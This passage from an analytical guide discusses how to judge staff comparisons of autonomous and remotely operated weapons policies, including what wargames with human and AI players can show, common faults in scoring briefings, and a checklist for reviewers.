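The team drew the 25 scenarios and the 20,000 from the same ranges, so it never tested the strategies against a future outside them. The model let each submarine arrive at most six months early or late, but real programs can slip by years. The finding that late deliveries hardly affected availability may be due more to that narrow range than to anything about submarines. A staff comparing weapons policies would face the same problem if it assumed that jamming could not get much worse than it is in Ukraine.

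### What wargames can contribute

In a wargame, people play the opposing sides, so they can come up with enemy responses that a spreadsheet can't. The enemy's players may set out decoys, move radars next to apartment buildings or treat a lost drone as an attack. Their moves can expose a scenario or criterion missing from the evaluation. Wargames can also change minds. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) recounts how the 1983 American game Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange, which helped shift US policy away from the idea that leaders could control nuclear escalation.

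Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020) examined a question close to that of lost links in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*. They adapted a commercial tabletop game between company-sized American and Russian forces, adding rules for jamming and for remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. Enemy players exploited the weaknesses of remotely operated vehicles more easily than those of autonomous or crewed vehicles. Commanders used the robots as armed scouts and often as bait.

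The games only weakly support the claim that remote control is a weakness under jamming. There were just two, and the designers wrote the rules on what jamming does, so the games could not show how often jamming works. The players' discussions were probably more useful than the outcomes, because they led players to change how they used the vehicles and to identify limits that engineers would have to fix before commanders would accept the vehicles.

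Larger games can work as experiments. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gathered 214 national security experts in 48 teams for a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. Each team advised the president on firing rules for a carrier group's new AI-enabled defenses. Teams could let the AI choose targets and fire, let the AI choose targets while a person fired, or leave both to people. Players read in the briefing, the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023), that full autonomy would raise combat effectiveness by 25–30 percent.

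The organizers told some teams, chosen at random, that the system assessed threats correctly 70–85 percent of the time, and told others 95–99 percent. They also varied how well the crew had trained. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on the firing rules the teams chose. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports that differences in AI capability also had no observable effect on players' strategy in crisis games run as a randomized trial in early 2023.

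This is some evidence against the idea that better test results will make officials use a weapon more carefully. But with about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, the Taiwan game would usually have missed a moderate effect, such as a rise from half of the teams to two-thirds. The players were also managing a one-week crisis, while officials who approve a weapon in peacetime have more time to read test reports.

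Games with people are slow to run, so a staff may want to use AI players instead. Lamparth and colleagues also gave the scenario to three OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. The models agreed with the experts on many actions, but describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to the choices. Today's models are far more capable, but before trusting simulated players, a staff should still test whether changing their descriptions changes their choices.

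No wargame can supply the 6 in "6 unintended engagements per 1,000 sorties." That has to come from trials.

### Common faults

Some faults are honest mistakes, and others help a favored option win. Either way, they leave signs that an outsider can look for.

- **Weak options that flatter a favorite.** The sign is an option that loses to another on every criterion, or a winner that changes when the reader deletes the option in last place. Ranking methods are especially vulnerable to this.
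- **No baseline.** The briefing says that a policy "halves errors" without saying what it halves them from. In the example, leaving out the present rules would hide the fact that human choice completes fewer jammed missions than they do.
- **Criteria chosen after the answer.** The final briefing contains a criterion that is missing from the staff's early notes, or the favorite comes first on every criterion. Real policies nearly always do badly on something. The combination in the example comes last on both time and cost.
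- **A legal minimum traded against speed.** Compliance with the law of war appears as a row with a weight. Suppose the staff gave it a weight of 0.20 and shrank the others to fit. An unlawful weapon that averaged 90 on the other criteria would total 72, while lawful human choice would total 70.4. The unlawful weapon should have been screened out before scoring.
- **False precision.** The briefing declares a winner by a margin smaller than the uncertainty in a single input. Human choice's one-point lead is an example, because uncertainty about bounded autonomy's error rate alone could move its total by much more than that.

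### A checklist for judging someone else's comparison

1. Does the comparison state who is deciding, which weapons the decision covers and over what period?
2. Does it include the present rules, and does it separate what they allow from what the Pentagon does now?
3. Could a reasonable official choose each option? Does the list include sensible combinations?
4. Did every option pass the legal test before anyone scored it?
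5. Did the staff fix the criteria before it saw any scores, and does any effect appear under two of them?
6. Can you see the raw figures, and does each one say whether somebody measured, estimated or assumed it?
7. Do the weights reflect the range between the worst and best levels? Ask what one fewer unintended engagement is worth in months or dollars, and whether the decision-maker would accept that price.
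8. How far does the largest weight have to move before the winner changes?
9. Does the winner still do tolerably when the link is cut, when it is intermittent and when it works?
10. Which assumption would sink the winner if it were wrong, and who is responsible for checking it?
11. Does the winner depend on work that nobody has paid for or staffed, such as testing?

If a comparison fails the fourth question, the staff should redo it before anyone looks at the totals. If the eighth question is unanswered, a reader can often work out the answer from the published scores in a few minutes.
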